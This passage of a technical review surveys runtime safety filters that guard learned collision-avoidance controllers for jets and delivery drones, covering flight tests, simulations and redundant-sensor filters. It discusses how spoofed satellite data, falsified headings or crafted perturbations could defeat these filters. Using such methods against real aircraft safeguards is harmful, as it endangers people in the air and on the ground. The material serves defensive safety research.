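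An aircraft flying low may hit the ground if it descends to avoid an intruder. Auto ICAS, a combined system for avoiding both traffic and terrain, rules out such manoeuvres before choosing one. The alternative is to keep separate monitors and respond to the most urgent danger first. Hobbs and colleagues note that separate monitors are easier to verify and upgrade, but that avoiding one danger may take the aircraft across another boundary, such as the edge of its permitted airspace.

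### Blending the pilot's commands with a backup turn

Auto GCAS takes full control when it intervenes. In September 2024, a team working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a filter that takes control gradually. The aircraft was the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified for testing advanced flight software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report 14 test points over five flights. They know of no earlier flight of a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft with a filter based on control barrier functions.

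The filter, called Guardrails, enforced limits on altitude, the g-force the pilot feels, and horizontal position. The position limit was a geofence, a virtual boundary the aircraft must not cross. The primary system was a human pilot who was told to try to break the limits.

The fallback is a level turn of 180 degrees, in whichever direction is shorter. At each update, Guardrails simulates this turn from the current state and records the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It also checks whether the aircraft would complete the turn. The lower of the two values is the overall margin, h. The filter then mixes the commands:

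command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command

λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

The constant β sets how sharply the filter reacts. With β = 1, a margin of 3 gives the backup about 5% of the control, and a margin of 1 gives it 37%. At a margin of zero the backup has complete control, and its turn from there keeps the aircraft within the limits. Most barrier filters instead solve a small optimisation problem to find the nearest safe command, which requires calculating how the margin responds to each state variable. Blending avoids this calculation, which becomes computationally demanding for an aircraft model with eight variables.

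In the altitude test, the floor was 18,700 feet and the ceiling was 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to push through the ceiling and later the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. The pilot kept partial control throughout, and λ dropped quickly when the pilot steered away from a limit. But while the pilot was pushing against the limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between pilot and backup. A sharper response would reduce the bouncing but take more control from the pilot, and the team chose to leave the pilot in control. The filter also began to act well above the floor, earlier than it needed to.

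In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft hardly responded.

The hardest tests combined all three limits. In one, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees along the fence and returned control when the pilot turned away. The pilot then rolled 75 degrees the other way and flew at the fence again with the nose down, reaching the altitude floor at the same time. Guardrails let the pilot pull up but limited the command to 4 g. This leaves little margin, since holding altitude in a 75-degree bank takes about 3.9 g. In another test, ten minutes of similar attempts did not breach the fence or the floor.

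The measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The team had capped the command independently of the simulated turn and assumed that the aircraft would follow it smoothly, but the real controls overshot. Singletary and colleagues say that a larger margin or a better model of the controls could remove these violations. Their model also treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed, although the jet lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. The guarantee applies to the model, so the evidence that the model was accurate enough for these manoeuvres comes from the flights.

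### From fixed limits to traffic

In these flights, Auto GCAS and Guardrails each backed up a human pilot, not a neural traffic-avoidance system, and the danger was terrain, a fixed boundary or excessive g-force. An AI pilot can fly the VISTA, but the Guardrails tests did not use one. Of the four, only the simulated F-16 study placed a shield around neural networks avoiding other aircraft.

Singletary and colleagues suggest extending Guardrails to traffic by using an evasive manoeuvre as the backup and including the distance to the other aircraft in the margin. Blending could then cause a problem that does not arise with a geofence. For example, an intruder might be straight ahead while the network commands a right turn and the backup is an equal left turn. With λ at one half, the turns would cancel and the aircraft would fly straight on. The backup would still take full control when the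 margin reached zero, so the guarantee would hold in the model, but the aircraft would have lost margin that either turn would have preserved. A backup that turns the same way as the network, where that is safe, would avoid this.

The filter would also need to know where the other aircraft is. To enforce the limits in the flight tests, it needed only the F-16's own state and a boundary that the team had set. The pilot tried to break those limits, which was a demanding test of how the filter handled bad commands, but the team did not falsify any measurements. If the navigation system placed the jet a mile farther from the geofence than it was, Guardrails would enforce a boundary a mile beyond the real one.

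## Filters for drone separation when satellite positions are false

None of the shields described so far was tested with falsified measurements. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) gave two shield designs the same false positions as the neural network they protected and counted the NMACs. The first design corrects the network's command, as most shields do, and made no measurable difference. The second corrects the readings before they reach the network, and cut NMACs by about 90%.

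### Drones that share their errors

The simulation covers small delivery drones flying over a city. Their routes are about 10 km long and cross or merge, and each episode has about 65 drones. The drones have the performance of Amazon's MK30, which cruises at 20 m/s and can fly at 7.5 to 36 m/s. They stay on fixed routes, so they can avoid each other only by changing speed. Each drone's network can lower or raise the drone's speed by 2.57 m/s or leave it unchanged. Two drones that pass within 100 m of each other horizontally count as an NMAC.

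The network learned a policy for this task, meaning a rule for choosing commands, by reinforcement learning with accurate data. It almost never allows an NMAC when the data it receives are accurate.

Each policy reads its own drone's position and speed from satellite navigation. It gets those of nearby drones from Remote ID, the broadcast in which drones report their identity and position, and that data also comes from satellite receivers. Radar verifies the positions of commercial aircraft but not those of small drones, as Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*. Bad satellite data can therefore corrupt a policy's data on its own drone and all nearby drones at once. In cities, reflections from buildings alone can cause errors of 10 to 60 m.

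Zongo and Wei allowed errors of up to 60 m in each horizontal coordinate and 2 m/s in speed. A severity R between 0 and 1 scales both limits, so at R = 0.5 they are 30 m and 1 m/s. The errors always made the drones seem farther apart and closing more slowly than they were. Zongo and Wei kept headings accurate, assuming they come from a magnetic compass and inertial sensors. They ran 100 episodes at each setting.

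### Two uses of the same worst case

Both filters assume a limit on the error, for example that each drone is within 42 m of its reported position. Of all the traffic states that fit the readings, each filter picks the most dangerous, in which the drones are as close together and approaching each other as fast as the assumed error allows.

It measures danger with a control barrier function:

h = (separation² − 100²) + α × (relative position · relative velocity)

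The first part is positive when the drones are more than 100 m apart. The dot product in the second part is negative when they are approaching each other, and α, in seconds, sets how much the approach counts. Two drones that are 100 m apart and still closing have a negative h, so keeping h positive stops them from coming any nearer. The rule is that h may fall by at most 20% in one second:

h(next) ≥ 0.8 · h(now)

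The action filter predicts h one second ahead for each of the three possible commands, starting from the most dangerous state. If the policy's command satisfies the rule, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that satisfies the rule. If no command does, it uses the one with the highest predicted h.

The observation filter replaces the reported positions and speeds with those of the most dangerous state, then passes them to the policy. It is an unusual shield because it has no fallback and never changes the policy's commands.

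Suppose one drone is catching up with another on the same route, and α is 5 s. The readings show a gap of 250 m, closing at 10 m/s. The right-hand column assumes errors of up to 42 m and 1.4 m/s for each drone, the limits at R = 0.7.

| | Readings at face value | Most dangerous state |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 250 m | 166 m |
| Closing speed | 10 m/s | 12.8 m/s |
| h now | 40,000 | 6,932 |
| Lowest h allowed after one second | 32,000 | 5,546 |
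| h after holding speed | 35,600 | 3,665 |
| h after slowing down | 39,829 | 6,297 |

If the readings are taken at face value, holding speed passes the action filter's check. In the most dangerous state, holding speed fails and slowing down passes, so the filter would slow the drone even if the policy chose to hold speed. If later readings are consistent with these, the filter will slow the drone for three seconds in a row, by a total of 7.7 m/s, before it allows the drone to hold speed. The observation filter would instead give the policy a gap of 166 m, closing at 12.8 m/s, and let the policy choose the action.

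### What happened to the collision rate

With the action filter, the number of NMACs and the minimum separations were statistically indistinguishable from those of the unprotected policy, whatever error the filter assumed. The observation filter, with an assumed severity of 0.7 and α at 5 s, gave these results:

| Severity R | Position error limit | NMACs per episode, no filter | NMACs per episode, observation filter |
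|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 21 m | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean of all levels tested | | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The means include levels of R that the table doesn't list, because the team raised R in steps of 0.05. The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 m.

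With accurate data, the observation filter raised the NMAC rate from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, or from two NMACs to eight over 100 episodes. Chance may account for part of this increase, since a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine if the true rates were equal. At R = 0.5, the filter reduced NMACs from 31 to one, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The filter may reduce efficiency when position data is accurate, though, because it makes drones brake for dangers that don't exist. Zongo and Wei expect this to lengthen flights and reduce the number of drones the routes can carry, but they did not measure either effect.

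### Why correcting the command did not help

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the different time horizons of the barrier rule and the policy. The barrier rule tests separation and closing speed over a single second. The policy has learned, over millions of simulated interactions, sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer period, so an override can satisfy the rule and still disrupt the sequence. In the worked example, the action filter slows the drone by 7.7 m/s in three seconds, which protects it from the drone ahead but lets any drone behind catch up.

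*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general form of this problem, in which each pair of aircraft may be able to avoid a collision but the group as a whole cannot, because the manoeuvre that resolves one conflict makes another unavoidable.

The override rates only partly support the explanation that the action filter disrupted the policy. When the filter assumed the maximum error and the actual error was small, it overrode nearly every command without reducing NMACs, which is consistent with disruption. At assumed severities of 0.7 or less, however, it changed relatively few commands. A simpler explanation for those settings is that the changes were too few to affect the number of NMACs.

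Changing α provides more evidence. A larger α makes the rule react to approaches that are still far from dangerous. With α at 20 s, the worked example fails even at face value, because h is only 2,500 and holding speed would take it to −400. The action filter performed worse as α increased. NMAC rates were moderate at 1 s and approached those of the unprotected policy at 10 s, which implies the filter helped somewhat at the lowest setting. The paper is inconsistent about the 20 s results. Its text describes the action filter as worse than no filter, but a figure caption says only that the rates approach the unfiltered level.

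The observation filter performed about equally well at every α. This follows from its design, though Zongo and Wei present it as robustness. Their formulas for the corrected positions and speeds don't contain α, so the policy receives the same input whatever α is.

The comparison was also a hard test for the action filter, because Zongo and Wei wrote the barrier by hand, added it to a policy trained without it, and let the filter choose from only three coarse commands. They do not conclude that such filters are ineffective in general.

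Training the policy together with its filter can reduce near collisions. Choi and colleagues switched on an action filter halfway through training and gradually increased the separation it enforced. They also penalised some policies for approaching several aircraft at once. They tested the policies in simulations with accurate positions. When eight air taxis merged into one corridor, near collisions occurred in 0.055% of recorded moments for a policy trained without the filter, 0.042% for one trained with it, and 0.021% for one trained with both the filter and the penalty. Where two corridors crossed, however, training with the filter alone raised the figure from 0.058% to 0.129%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.056%.

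A policy can also come to depend on its filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained a policy with a filter that corrected every unsafe command. When they removed the filter, the policy collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had prevented the consequences of bad commands during training, so the policy had never learned to avoid giving them. Zongo and Wei had the opposite mismatch, because their filter was added to a policy that had learned to manage traffic without one.

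### Assuming the worst or taking a vote

Peng Wei's group had tried changing a policy's input before. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) made five copies of each reading with random noise added, ran the policy on all of them, and took a majority vote on whether the aircraft should slow down, hold or speed up. They also switched off random parts of the network on each run so that the vote reflected the network's own uncertainty, and neither step required retraining.

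They tested this on simulated airliners flying route layouts that were not used to train the policy. In 50 simulations of one layout, the average number of aircraft that crossed the sector without a conflict (passing within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft) rose from 24.6 to 27.6 with both steps, and to 28.6 with the noisy copies alone.

A vote helps when a small change in the reading would reverse the decision. It offers little protection against a falsified position, because every copy is centred on the same false value. If false data place an intruder 84 m too far away, the five copies scatter around that false position. The observation filter of Zongo and Wei avoids this by moving every reading in the dangerous direction. The filter requires knowing how large the error can be, but not a second, independent sensor, which is the usual remedy for a common-cause failure.

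### The missing guarantee

Zongo and Wei acknowledge that the observation filter has no formal certificate. Its safety depends on how the policy responds to the corrected observations, and nobody has proved anything about that response. Some corrected observations may also be unlike any in the policy's training. They found no sign of this causing problems in their tests, probably because the worst-case states still resemble ordinary encounters.

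In theory, the action filter guarantees that h stays positive whatever the policy does, provided that h starts positive and every command satisfies the rule. The paper suggests that a regulator who requires proof might prefer the filter for this reason, despite its poorer results.

But the results cast doubt on whether the guarantee applied in these tests. A command that satisfied the rule was almost always available, yet the NMACs continued. Errors larger than the filter assumed cannot fully explain this, because the filter did no better when it assumed the maximum error, which the actual error never exceeded. One possible cause is that the prediction holds the other drone's speed constant, although that drone's policy may change it in the same second. Another is that h may already have been negative, in which case the rule requires only that the shortfall shrink by a fifth each second.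 In the worked example, if the speeds have not changed, h in the most dangerous state is negative when the reported gap is below about 221 m. The study does not establish which assumption failed.

Control theory offers more rigorous filters. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) requires a command that is safe for every state consistent with the reading. Zongo and Wei's action filter checks only the possible state in which h is lowest now, although h might fall faster from another. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) aims to keep the system within its original limits when the error is small and within somewhat wider limits when it is larger. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that a filter can keep the true system safe using only estimated states. All of these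 methods filter commands and need a bound on the error.

To certify the observation filter, engineers would have to prove something about the policy itself. Gadipudi and colleagues supply part of such a proof. They trained a new policy to imitate the filter's corrections, so that it could fly without the filter. Suppose that this policy never lets the margin fall faster than the filter would allow by more than ν. If the filter limits the rate of fall to k times the margin, then

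margin ≥ −ν/k

at every later time, provided that the margin was not negative at the start. With k at 2 per second, an excess of up to 0.1 m/s would cost at most 5 cm of margin, however long the flight. The theorem applies to vehicles whose velocity follows the command immediately, and it assumes accurate sensing. Nobody has yet combined a policy of this kind with a worst-case picture of the traffic.

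### When the assumed error is wrong

The observation filter worked best when the actual error was close to the assumed one. The errors in the test made the drones' reported positions too far apart, and the filter moved them back together, so at R = 0.7 the correction roughly cancelled the error. With smaller errors the filter made the policy too cautious, and with larger ones it corrected only part of the error.

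Zongo and Wei varied the severity that the filter assumes. At 0.1, the filter moved each drone by only 6 m, and the NMAC rate stayed high, close to that of the unprotected policy, when the actual severity was 0.25 or higher. At 1.0, it moved each drone by 60 m and caused false alarms when the data were nearly accurate. They suggest 0.7 to 1.0 for streets between tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 for suburbs. The actual severity is unknown in flight, so designers would have to choose the setting from measurements of satellite reception along the routes.

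Such measurements can describe errors caused by reflections from buildings, but they don't limit the error an attacker can cause. Suppose false data shift the reported positions of two drones by 150 m each, so that a true gap of 100 m appears as 400 m. A filter that allows for 42 m of error per drone would report a gap of 316 m, and the policy would be unlikely to slow the drones.

The test also leaves out attacks that make drones seem closer together than they are. The filter would make them seem closer still, so the policy would brake even harder for a danger that does not exist. The higher NMAC rate with accurate data suggests this could be harmful in dense traffic.

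The filter assumes that every reported heading is correct, so an attacker who could falsify headings could defeat it, according to the paper describing it. For example, two drones flying straight at each other at 20 m/s each have a closing speed of 40 m/s. If a false heading makes one of them appear to be crossing at a right angle, the closing speed appears to be only 20 m/s. The filter allows for speed errors of 1.4 m/s per drone, which covers little of this 20 m/s error. Detecting the false heading would require another source of information, such as a camera that tracks the drone's motion.

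### Training the policy to expect false data

A policy can instead learn to cope with false readings before it flies. Zongo and colleagues trained one this way in March 2026 for similar traffic. They took a policy trained on accurate data and continued training a copy of it with some readings replaced by false ones. The false readings stayed within the limits later used in the filter study, except that they also included heading errors of up to 5 degrees.

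Training penalised the copy for choosing differently in the true and false versions of the same situation, and for drifting from the original policy's behaviour on accurate data. Without the drift penalty, training became unstable and the policy performed badly even with accurate data. Removing the inconsistency penalty instead made the policy's performance fall sharply once more than about half of the readings were false.

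The retrained policy kept NMACs near zero until about 35% of the readings were false, compared with 25% for the original. At 95%, it had roughly 5 NMACs per episode and the original about 18. These percentages are not comparable with the severities in the filter study, although both papers use the symbol R. Here, 35% means about a third of the readings are wrong by up to the full limit and the rest are accurate. In the filter study, a severity of 0.35 means every position may be wrong by up to 21 m.

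Zongo and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance the policy can lose:

loss ≤ γR/(1 − γ) · Q · √(2B)

Here γ is the discount factor, Q is the largest absolute score any command can have, and B measures how much the policy's choices differ between true and false readings. The limit grows in proportion to R, so performance should decline gradually as R rises. In practice the limit is loose. With R at 0.35 and γ at 0.99, the value used in training, the multiplier is about 35. No loss can exceed 2Q, so the limit is informative only if B is below about 0.0017, which means roughly that false readings change the command less than 3% of the time. The paper does not report B. The limit also applies to the policy's total score, not the number of collisions.

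The observation filter has probably not been tested against the most harmful errors possible within its own limits. Under nearly constant corruption, a policy trained on accurate data had about 18 NMACs per episode in the March study and 0.67 in the July study, although both set the same limits on position and speed errors. Differences in traffic or training may account for some of this gap. But the false readings in March were chosen to exploit the policy's own estimates of which situations are good, and they included headings, whereas those in July only disguised separation and closing speed. Zongo and Wei propose testing the filter on the retrained policy, and expect the two methods to complement each other.

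The March training method sets each reading as true or false independently at each step, while a real attack usually shifts the reported position gradually in one direction. Zongo and colleagues expect the retrained policy's advantage to shrink against such persistent errors. They compared this policy only with the original, not with policies trained by other robust methods.

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained a policy on increasingly strong false readings of one kind, then tested it with a constant error in the drone's own satellite position. It completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the other robustly trained policies. A policy with no robust training did better than several of those other policies, so training against one kind of false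 data does not necessarily help against another.

However, a mission counted as completed if the drone reached its destination within 500 steps, even if it had come too close to an obstacle on the way. The team did count conflicts in a separate comparison of versions of its own policy, and it chose which version to keep partly from those results. Like the main test, that comparison used a constant position error, so the choice depended partly on how each version handled a similar attack.

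### Switching between policies in flight

Different policies may cope best with different strengths of attack, so a drone could carry several and switch between them. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) simulates one drone flying past four moving obstacles. The drone had one ordinary policy and four trained against an opponent that controlled 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each command.

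A selector keeps a record of each policy's successes and failures. At each step it draws a random score for every policy, with higher scores more likely for those with better records, and uses the policy with the highest score. Policies with short records have more variable scores, so the selector still tries them occasionally. It also gives old results less and less weight, so it can switch policies when the attack changes. In the simulations, the policy trained at 30% was the least affected by most strengths of attack, but the one trained at 20% was better at one intermediate strength.

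Switching produced about 5% more conflict-free paths than one established robust training method and about 10% more than another. The number of conflicts varied less between episodes with the first of those methods, but its overall rewards, which include path length, were lower.

The team also ran a spoofing test, in which false data shifted the drone's own position by 0.04 to 0.06 units at each step. If the shifts don't accumulate, the error was about 3% of the drone's protected radius of 1.5 units, whereas the 60 m error in the filter study was 60% of the NMAC distance. The switching system followed a more efficient path than the alternatives, but the team published rewards for this test, not counts of conflicts.

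Unlike the Simplex design, this system has no trusted fallback, because every policy it can switch to is a neural network that receives the same false data. The selector also needs a way to judge how well each policy is working. In the simulations, a policy counted as successful if its estimate of the situation from false readings was close to an estimate from accurate readings. A drone under attack could not make that comparison because it would not have the accurate readings.

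## Flight-control shields designed to withstand attacks

Before the drone studies, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* that false readings can mislead a learned avoidance system. They simulated one aircraft crossing a sector in which others followed fixed routes. One neural network scored each possible turn and speed change for progress towards the destination, and another scored it for safety. The system rejected any choice whose safety score was below a threshold. With ten routes and accurate readings, it had NMACs in 2% of test runs, compared with 11.8% for a similar system without the safety network.

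The safety network was in effect a monitor, but it received the same data as the rest of the system. When the team slightly altered those data at selected time steps, about a quarter of the total, the aircraft collided as often as when they altered the data at every step. The team tested four systems this way, and the selective changes clearly affected only the one that performed best on accurate data.

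The timing of false readings matters as well as their number. In the later drone study by Zongo and colleagues, false readings came at random times, so the policies might not tolerate the same share of them from an attacker who chose critical moments.

### A detector trained on failures

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, built a shield entirely from learned components. They took simulated runs in which a neural network controlled a vehicle safely and searched for small disturbances to the vehicle, at various points in the runs, that led the network to break a safety limit. They labelled the states that followed these disturbances as unsafe and those in safe runs as safe, then trained a detector to tell them apart.

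A second network, the auxiliary policy, learned to bring the vehicle back to states that the detector classed as safe. In operation, the detector checks the state at every step, and the auxiliary policy takes over if the detector classes the state as unsafe. Otherwise the original network stays in control. This is the same arrangement as in Simplex, but the team proved nothing about either the detector or the auxiliary policy.

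One of the 20 test cases was a simulated F-16 with no other aircraft to avoid. It started in a dive at about 3,300 to 3,600 feet, with its nose 65 to 73 degrees below the horizon. At its starting speed, it would have hit the ground in six to eight seconds. The network had to level the jet and keep its altitude, airspeed and angle to the airflow within set limits.

Random disturbances made the unshielded network break a limit in 0.01% of simulated flights, and attacks found by the search raised this to 2.6%. The shield defended against 96.4% of these attacks. A new search against the shielded system found 96.7% fewer unsafe states than the first.

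The second search is the harder test because the detector was trained on attacks on the original network. For a simulated humanoid robot, the shield stopped 91.9% of the attacks already found, but the second search found only 22.9% fewer unsafe states. The F-16 shield did well on both measures.

Xiong and colleagues state that their method gives no verifiable guarantee. Some disturbances leave the vehicle in a state from which no controller could recover it, and the detector may be wrong about states unlike those in its training data. Even when the detector is right, the auxiliary policy may fail.

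### Moving the aircraft or falsifying the reading

Xiong and colleagues call these disturbances adversarial attacks, but they changed the aircraft's real state, as a gust of wind might. The detector then received accurate data about the new state. Wang and colleagues changed only the data.

Suppose a jet is flying at 1,000 feet and a downdraught pushes it to 700. The altimeter reads 700, so the detector can assess whether the jet is in danger. Now suppose the jet really is at 700 feet but a falsified altimeter reads 1,000. The detector then evaluates the wrong state and may leave the network in control. Even if it switches to the auxiliary policy, the recovery will be based on the false altitude.

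The 96.4% figure is therefore evidence about recovery from real disturbances, and is no reason to expect similar protection against false readings. Better training might help a detector recognise a dangerous state, but it cannot recover an altitude missing from the data, so the shield needs other measurements to determine it.

### Finding every state that could be true

A group led from the California Institute of Technology has designed filters that use redundant sensors in this way. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) assume that at most s of a vehicle's p sensors are compromised and that these may report anything. The attacker may know everything about the vehicle and its defences. The designers do not know which sensors are compromised, but they assume that the set does not change. In later papers, the group calls this kind of filter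 a secure safety filter.

The filter keeps a short record of each sensor's readings and of the commands it has sent. For every group of p − s sensors, it checks whether any path that obeys the laws of motion would explain all their readings. If so, the state at the end of that path is plausible. Otherwise, at least one sensor in the group must be giving false readings, and the filter discards the group. The true state is always among the results, because at least one group contains only accurate sensors.

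The filter then looks for a command that is safe in every plausible state and as close as possible to the primary system's command. It tests commands with the same form of barrier rule that Zongo and Wei used, but it allows for a limited number of false sensors rather than errors of limited size.

The filter could prevent the NMAC in the earlier example of two crossing aircraft if the ownship had a second, accurate source for the intruder's altitude. In that example, the intruder is 300 feet above the ownship twelve seconds before their paths cross, but false data place it 300 feet below. The filter cannot determine which source is false, so it treats both altitudes as plausible. A climb of 1,500 feet per minute would be dangerous if the intruder were above, and a similar descent would be dangerous if it were below. Level flight leaves 300 feet of separation either way, so the filter would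 reject the network's climb and hold altitude.

### How many sensors it takes

The number of plausible states depends on how redundant the sensors are. It is finite if the vehicle's state could still be worked out after losing any s sensors, and only the true state remains if it could be worked out after losing any 2s sensors. With one false altimeter, for instance, two altimeters leave two possible altitudes, while three leave one, because the two accurate ones agree.

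The stronger condition works because any group of p − s sensors contains at most s false ones, so at least p − 2s are accurate. If those are enough to determine the state, a path that explains the whole group's readings must be the true path, even if the attacker coordinates the false readings. Al-Eryani proves that, with noise-free sensors, a run-time monitor that intervenes only at the safety boundary needs the same 2s redundancy, but only for the quantity that determines safety. In all these results, only sensors that can fail independently count.

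### Tests on simulated vehicles

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated vehicle moving in two dimensions. It had eight sensors, two each for its position and speed along each axis. Three sensors gave false readings, two for position and speed along one axis and one for position along the other. The sensors met the weaker redundancy condition for only one false sensor, so three could in principle have left infinitely many possible states.

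In this run, the sensor readings were consistent with four possible states. The false position and speed on the first axis agreed with each other, so either the true pair or the false pair could be correct. The filter could rule out a mix of the two, because successive positions would then have contradicted the speed. The other axis had two possible positions, which brought the total to four states. The filter found commands that were safe in all four and kept the vehicle within its limits.

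That version requires linear equations of motion, which rules out a vehicle that steers. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear motion. The paper simulates a steered ground vehicle with five sensors, which measure its two position coordinates, its heading, and its distance and bearing from a fixed point. The readings from any three sensors, together with their rates of change, are enough to determine the vehicle's state, except when it stands still or moves exactly along one of the coordinate axes.

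The remote primary system used only the two position sensors, and both gave false readings. Without the secure filter, these readings showed a normal journey while the vehicle left its permitted band. With the filter, which had access to all five sensors, the vehicle stayed inside the band. The filter changed commands only near the band's edge.

Real estimates are never exact, so this version also allows for a bounded error in the model of motion. If an attack-free estimate is always within a distance δ of the true state, and the sensors meet the 2s condition, every plausible state at the start of the record lies within 4δ of the true one. The uncertainty can grow as the filter projects those states forward to the present.

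### A drone inside a geofence

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a quadrotor, in simulation and in flight. The drone flew laps of a square path just inside a square geofence. The filter used two measurements of position and two of speed along each horizontal axis, eight in all, and could allow for any one of them being false. To account for sensor noise, it treated each plausible state as a small region instead of a point.

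The team falsified one reading of the drone's position along one axis in four ways. An ordinary safety filter, which trusted its data, gave these results:

| False reading | Simulation | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at a constant value | Left the geofence | Left the geofence |
| Scaled to 20% (simulation) or 25% (flight) of the true value | Left the geofence | Left the geofence |
| Shifted by 1/12 (simulation) or 1/2 (flight) of the distance from the centre to the fence | Stayed inside | Left the geofence |
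| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |

When the team switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the permitted area if it had left and resumed its laps. In the flight with the shifted reading, the filter kept the drone farther than necessary from one side of the fence. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier research on how false data that look normal can leave an ordinary safety filter inactive.

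The drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but in the reported flights the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, and the team falsified one copy in software. Ordinary noise therefore never made the two sets differ, as it would with separate sensors. The team plans to test independent sensors and physical attacks on them.

A physical attack could also produce more than the one false measurement the filter assumes. One spoofed satellite receiver could give false positions and speeds along both axes, making four of the eight measurements false. A false satellite signal that reached both receivers could corrupt all eight.

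### The cost in computing and caution

The computation needed to check every group of sensors grows quickly. With eight sensors, there are eight groups to check if one sensor may be false, and 56 if three may be. With 20 sensors, of which six may be false, there are 38,760. Tan and colleagues warned in 2024 that their method might not scale to large systems. The underlying problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

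When redundancy is high, the filter can take a shortcut by splitting the vehicle's motion into independent parts, calculating each part separately from each sensor that can measure it, and using the value that most sensors support. With less redundancy, compromised sensors may outnumber accurate ones for some part of the motion, and the filter may then accept the attacker's value.

The filter in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a bound on the barrier condition directly from the sensor data, without listing the plausible states. The bound is conservative, so the filter may reject commands that would have been safe in every plausible state. Another version tightens the bound by reconstructing part of the state, which takes more computing time.

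The guarantee holds only while some command is safe in every plausible state. With limited redundancy there may be no such command, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose that the two aircraft in the earlier example are six seconds from crossing, and that one source places the intruder 75 feet above the ownship and the other places it 75 feet below. At 1,500 feet per minute, the ownship can climb or descend 150 feet in that time. Climbing would bring it within 75 feet of the higher possible position, descending would bring it within 75 feet of the lower one, and staying level would leave it 75 feet from both. None of the three provides the required 100 feet in both cases, although a descent would be safe if the intruder were known to be above.

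In the drone tests, the filter commanded zero velocity whenever it found no safe command, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. This fallback is unnecessary with the 2s redundancy and an exact model of motion, because only one state is then plausible and a valid barrier function guarantees a safe command for it.

### Limiting the size of the error instead

If an attacker can alter every measurement, no group of sensors is accurate and this method fails. *GUARDIAN* (2026) instead assumes that the alterations are small. It protects a vehicle that uses a perception model to estimate its state. Network verification bounds how far altered measurements could shift the estimate, and the filter leaves a margin large enough to cover that shift.

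The margin varies because the same alteration can cause a large error in one place and a small one in another. In simulation, *GUARDIAN* kept every vehicle safe, while a standard reachability filter that treated the estimate as exact did not. *GUARDIAN* also tolerated larger estimation errors than several filters based on control barrier functions. As with the drone separation filters, its protection depends on the attacker staying within the assumed limit.

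### What traffic avoidance would need

The secure filters tested so far protect a vehicle from errors about its own state, which designers can measure with as many sensors as weight and cost allow. Designers have much less control over information about an intruder aircraft, which often comes from a single broadcast. An ADS-B broadcast reports position and speed separately, but both usually come from the same satellite receiver. A falsified broadcast can therefore give a position and speed that agree with each other, so the filter would have to count the whole broadcast as one source.

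To allow for one false source, the ownship would need at least two independent sources for the intruder's state, and three to be sure which was false. Possible sources include radar, a camera and interrogation of the intruder's transponder, which conventional systems already use to check ADS-B. Each source would have to provide enough information about range, direction and altitude for the redundancy condition to hold. The ownship also subtracts its own satellite position from the intruder's broadcast position to find the intruder's relative position. A false satellite signal reaching both aircraft could corrupt both positions, so the filter could not treat them as independent.

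Another difficulty is that a secure filter tests its sensors against the vehicle's known commands, but the intruder's commands are unknown. The filter would have to accept any path within the intruder's assumed limits. If the intruder can accelerate vertically at an eighth of gravity, as assumed in VerticalCAS, its altitude after five seconds could differ by 50 feet from a constant-rate prediction, so the filter could not reject a source as false for an error of that size. The nonlinear version already allows for bounded disturbances and would be a natural starting point, but those bounds would have to be much wider for an intruder than for the ownship.

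The sources may also disagree about whether an intruder exists. If a broadcast reports an aircraft that radar does not detect, the cautious response is to avoid it anyway. An attacker could exploit this by reporting enough false aircraft that no manoeuvre would safely avoid them all.

No secure safety filter for traffic avoidance appears to have been published. In March 2026, Zongo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier framework that gave formal guarantees for separating several aircraft, each acting on its own data, when the reported positions of both the ownship and its neighbours might be false. Their own policy does not compare independent data sources.

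## Conventional collision avoidance when its traffic data are false

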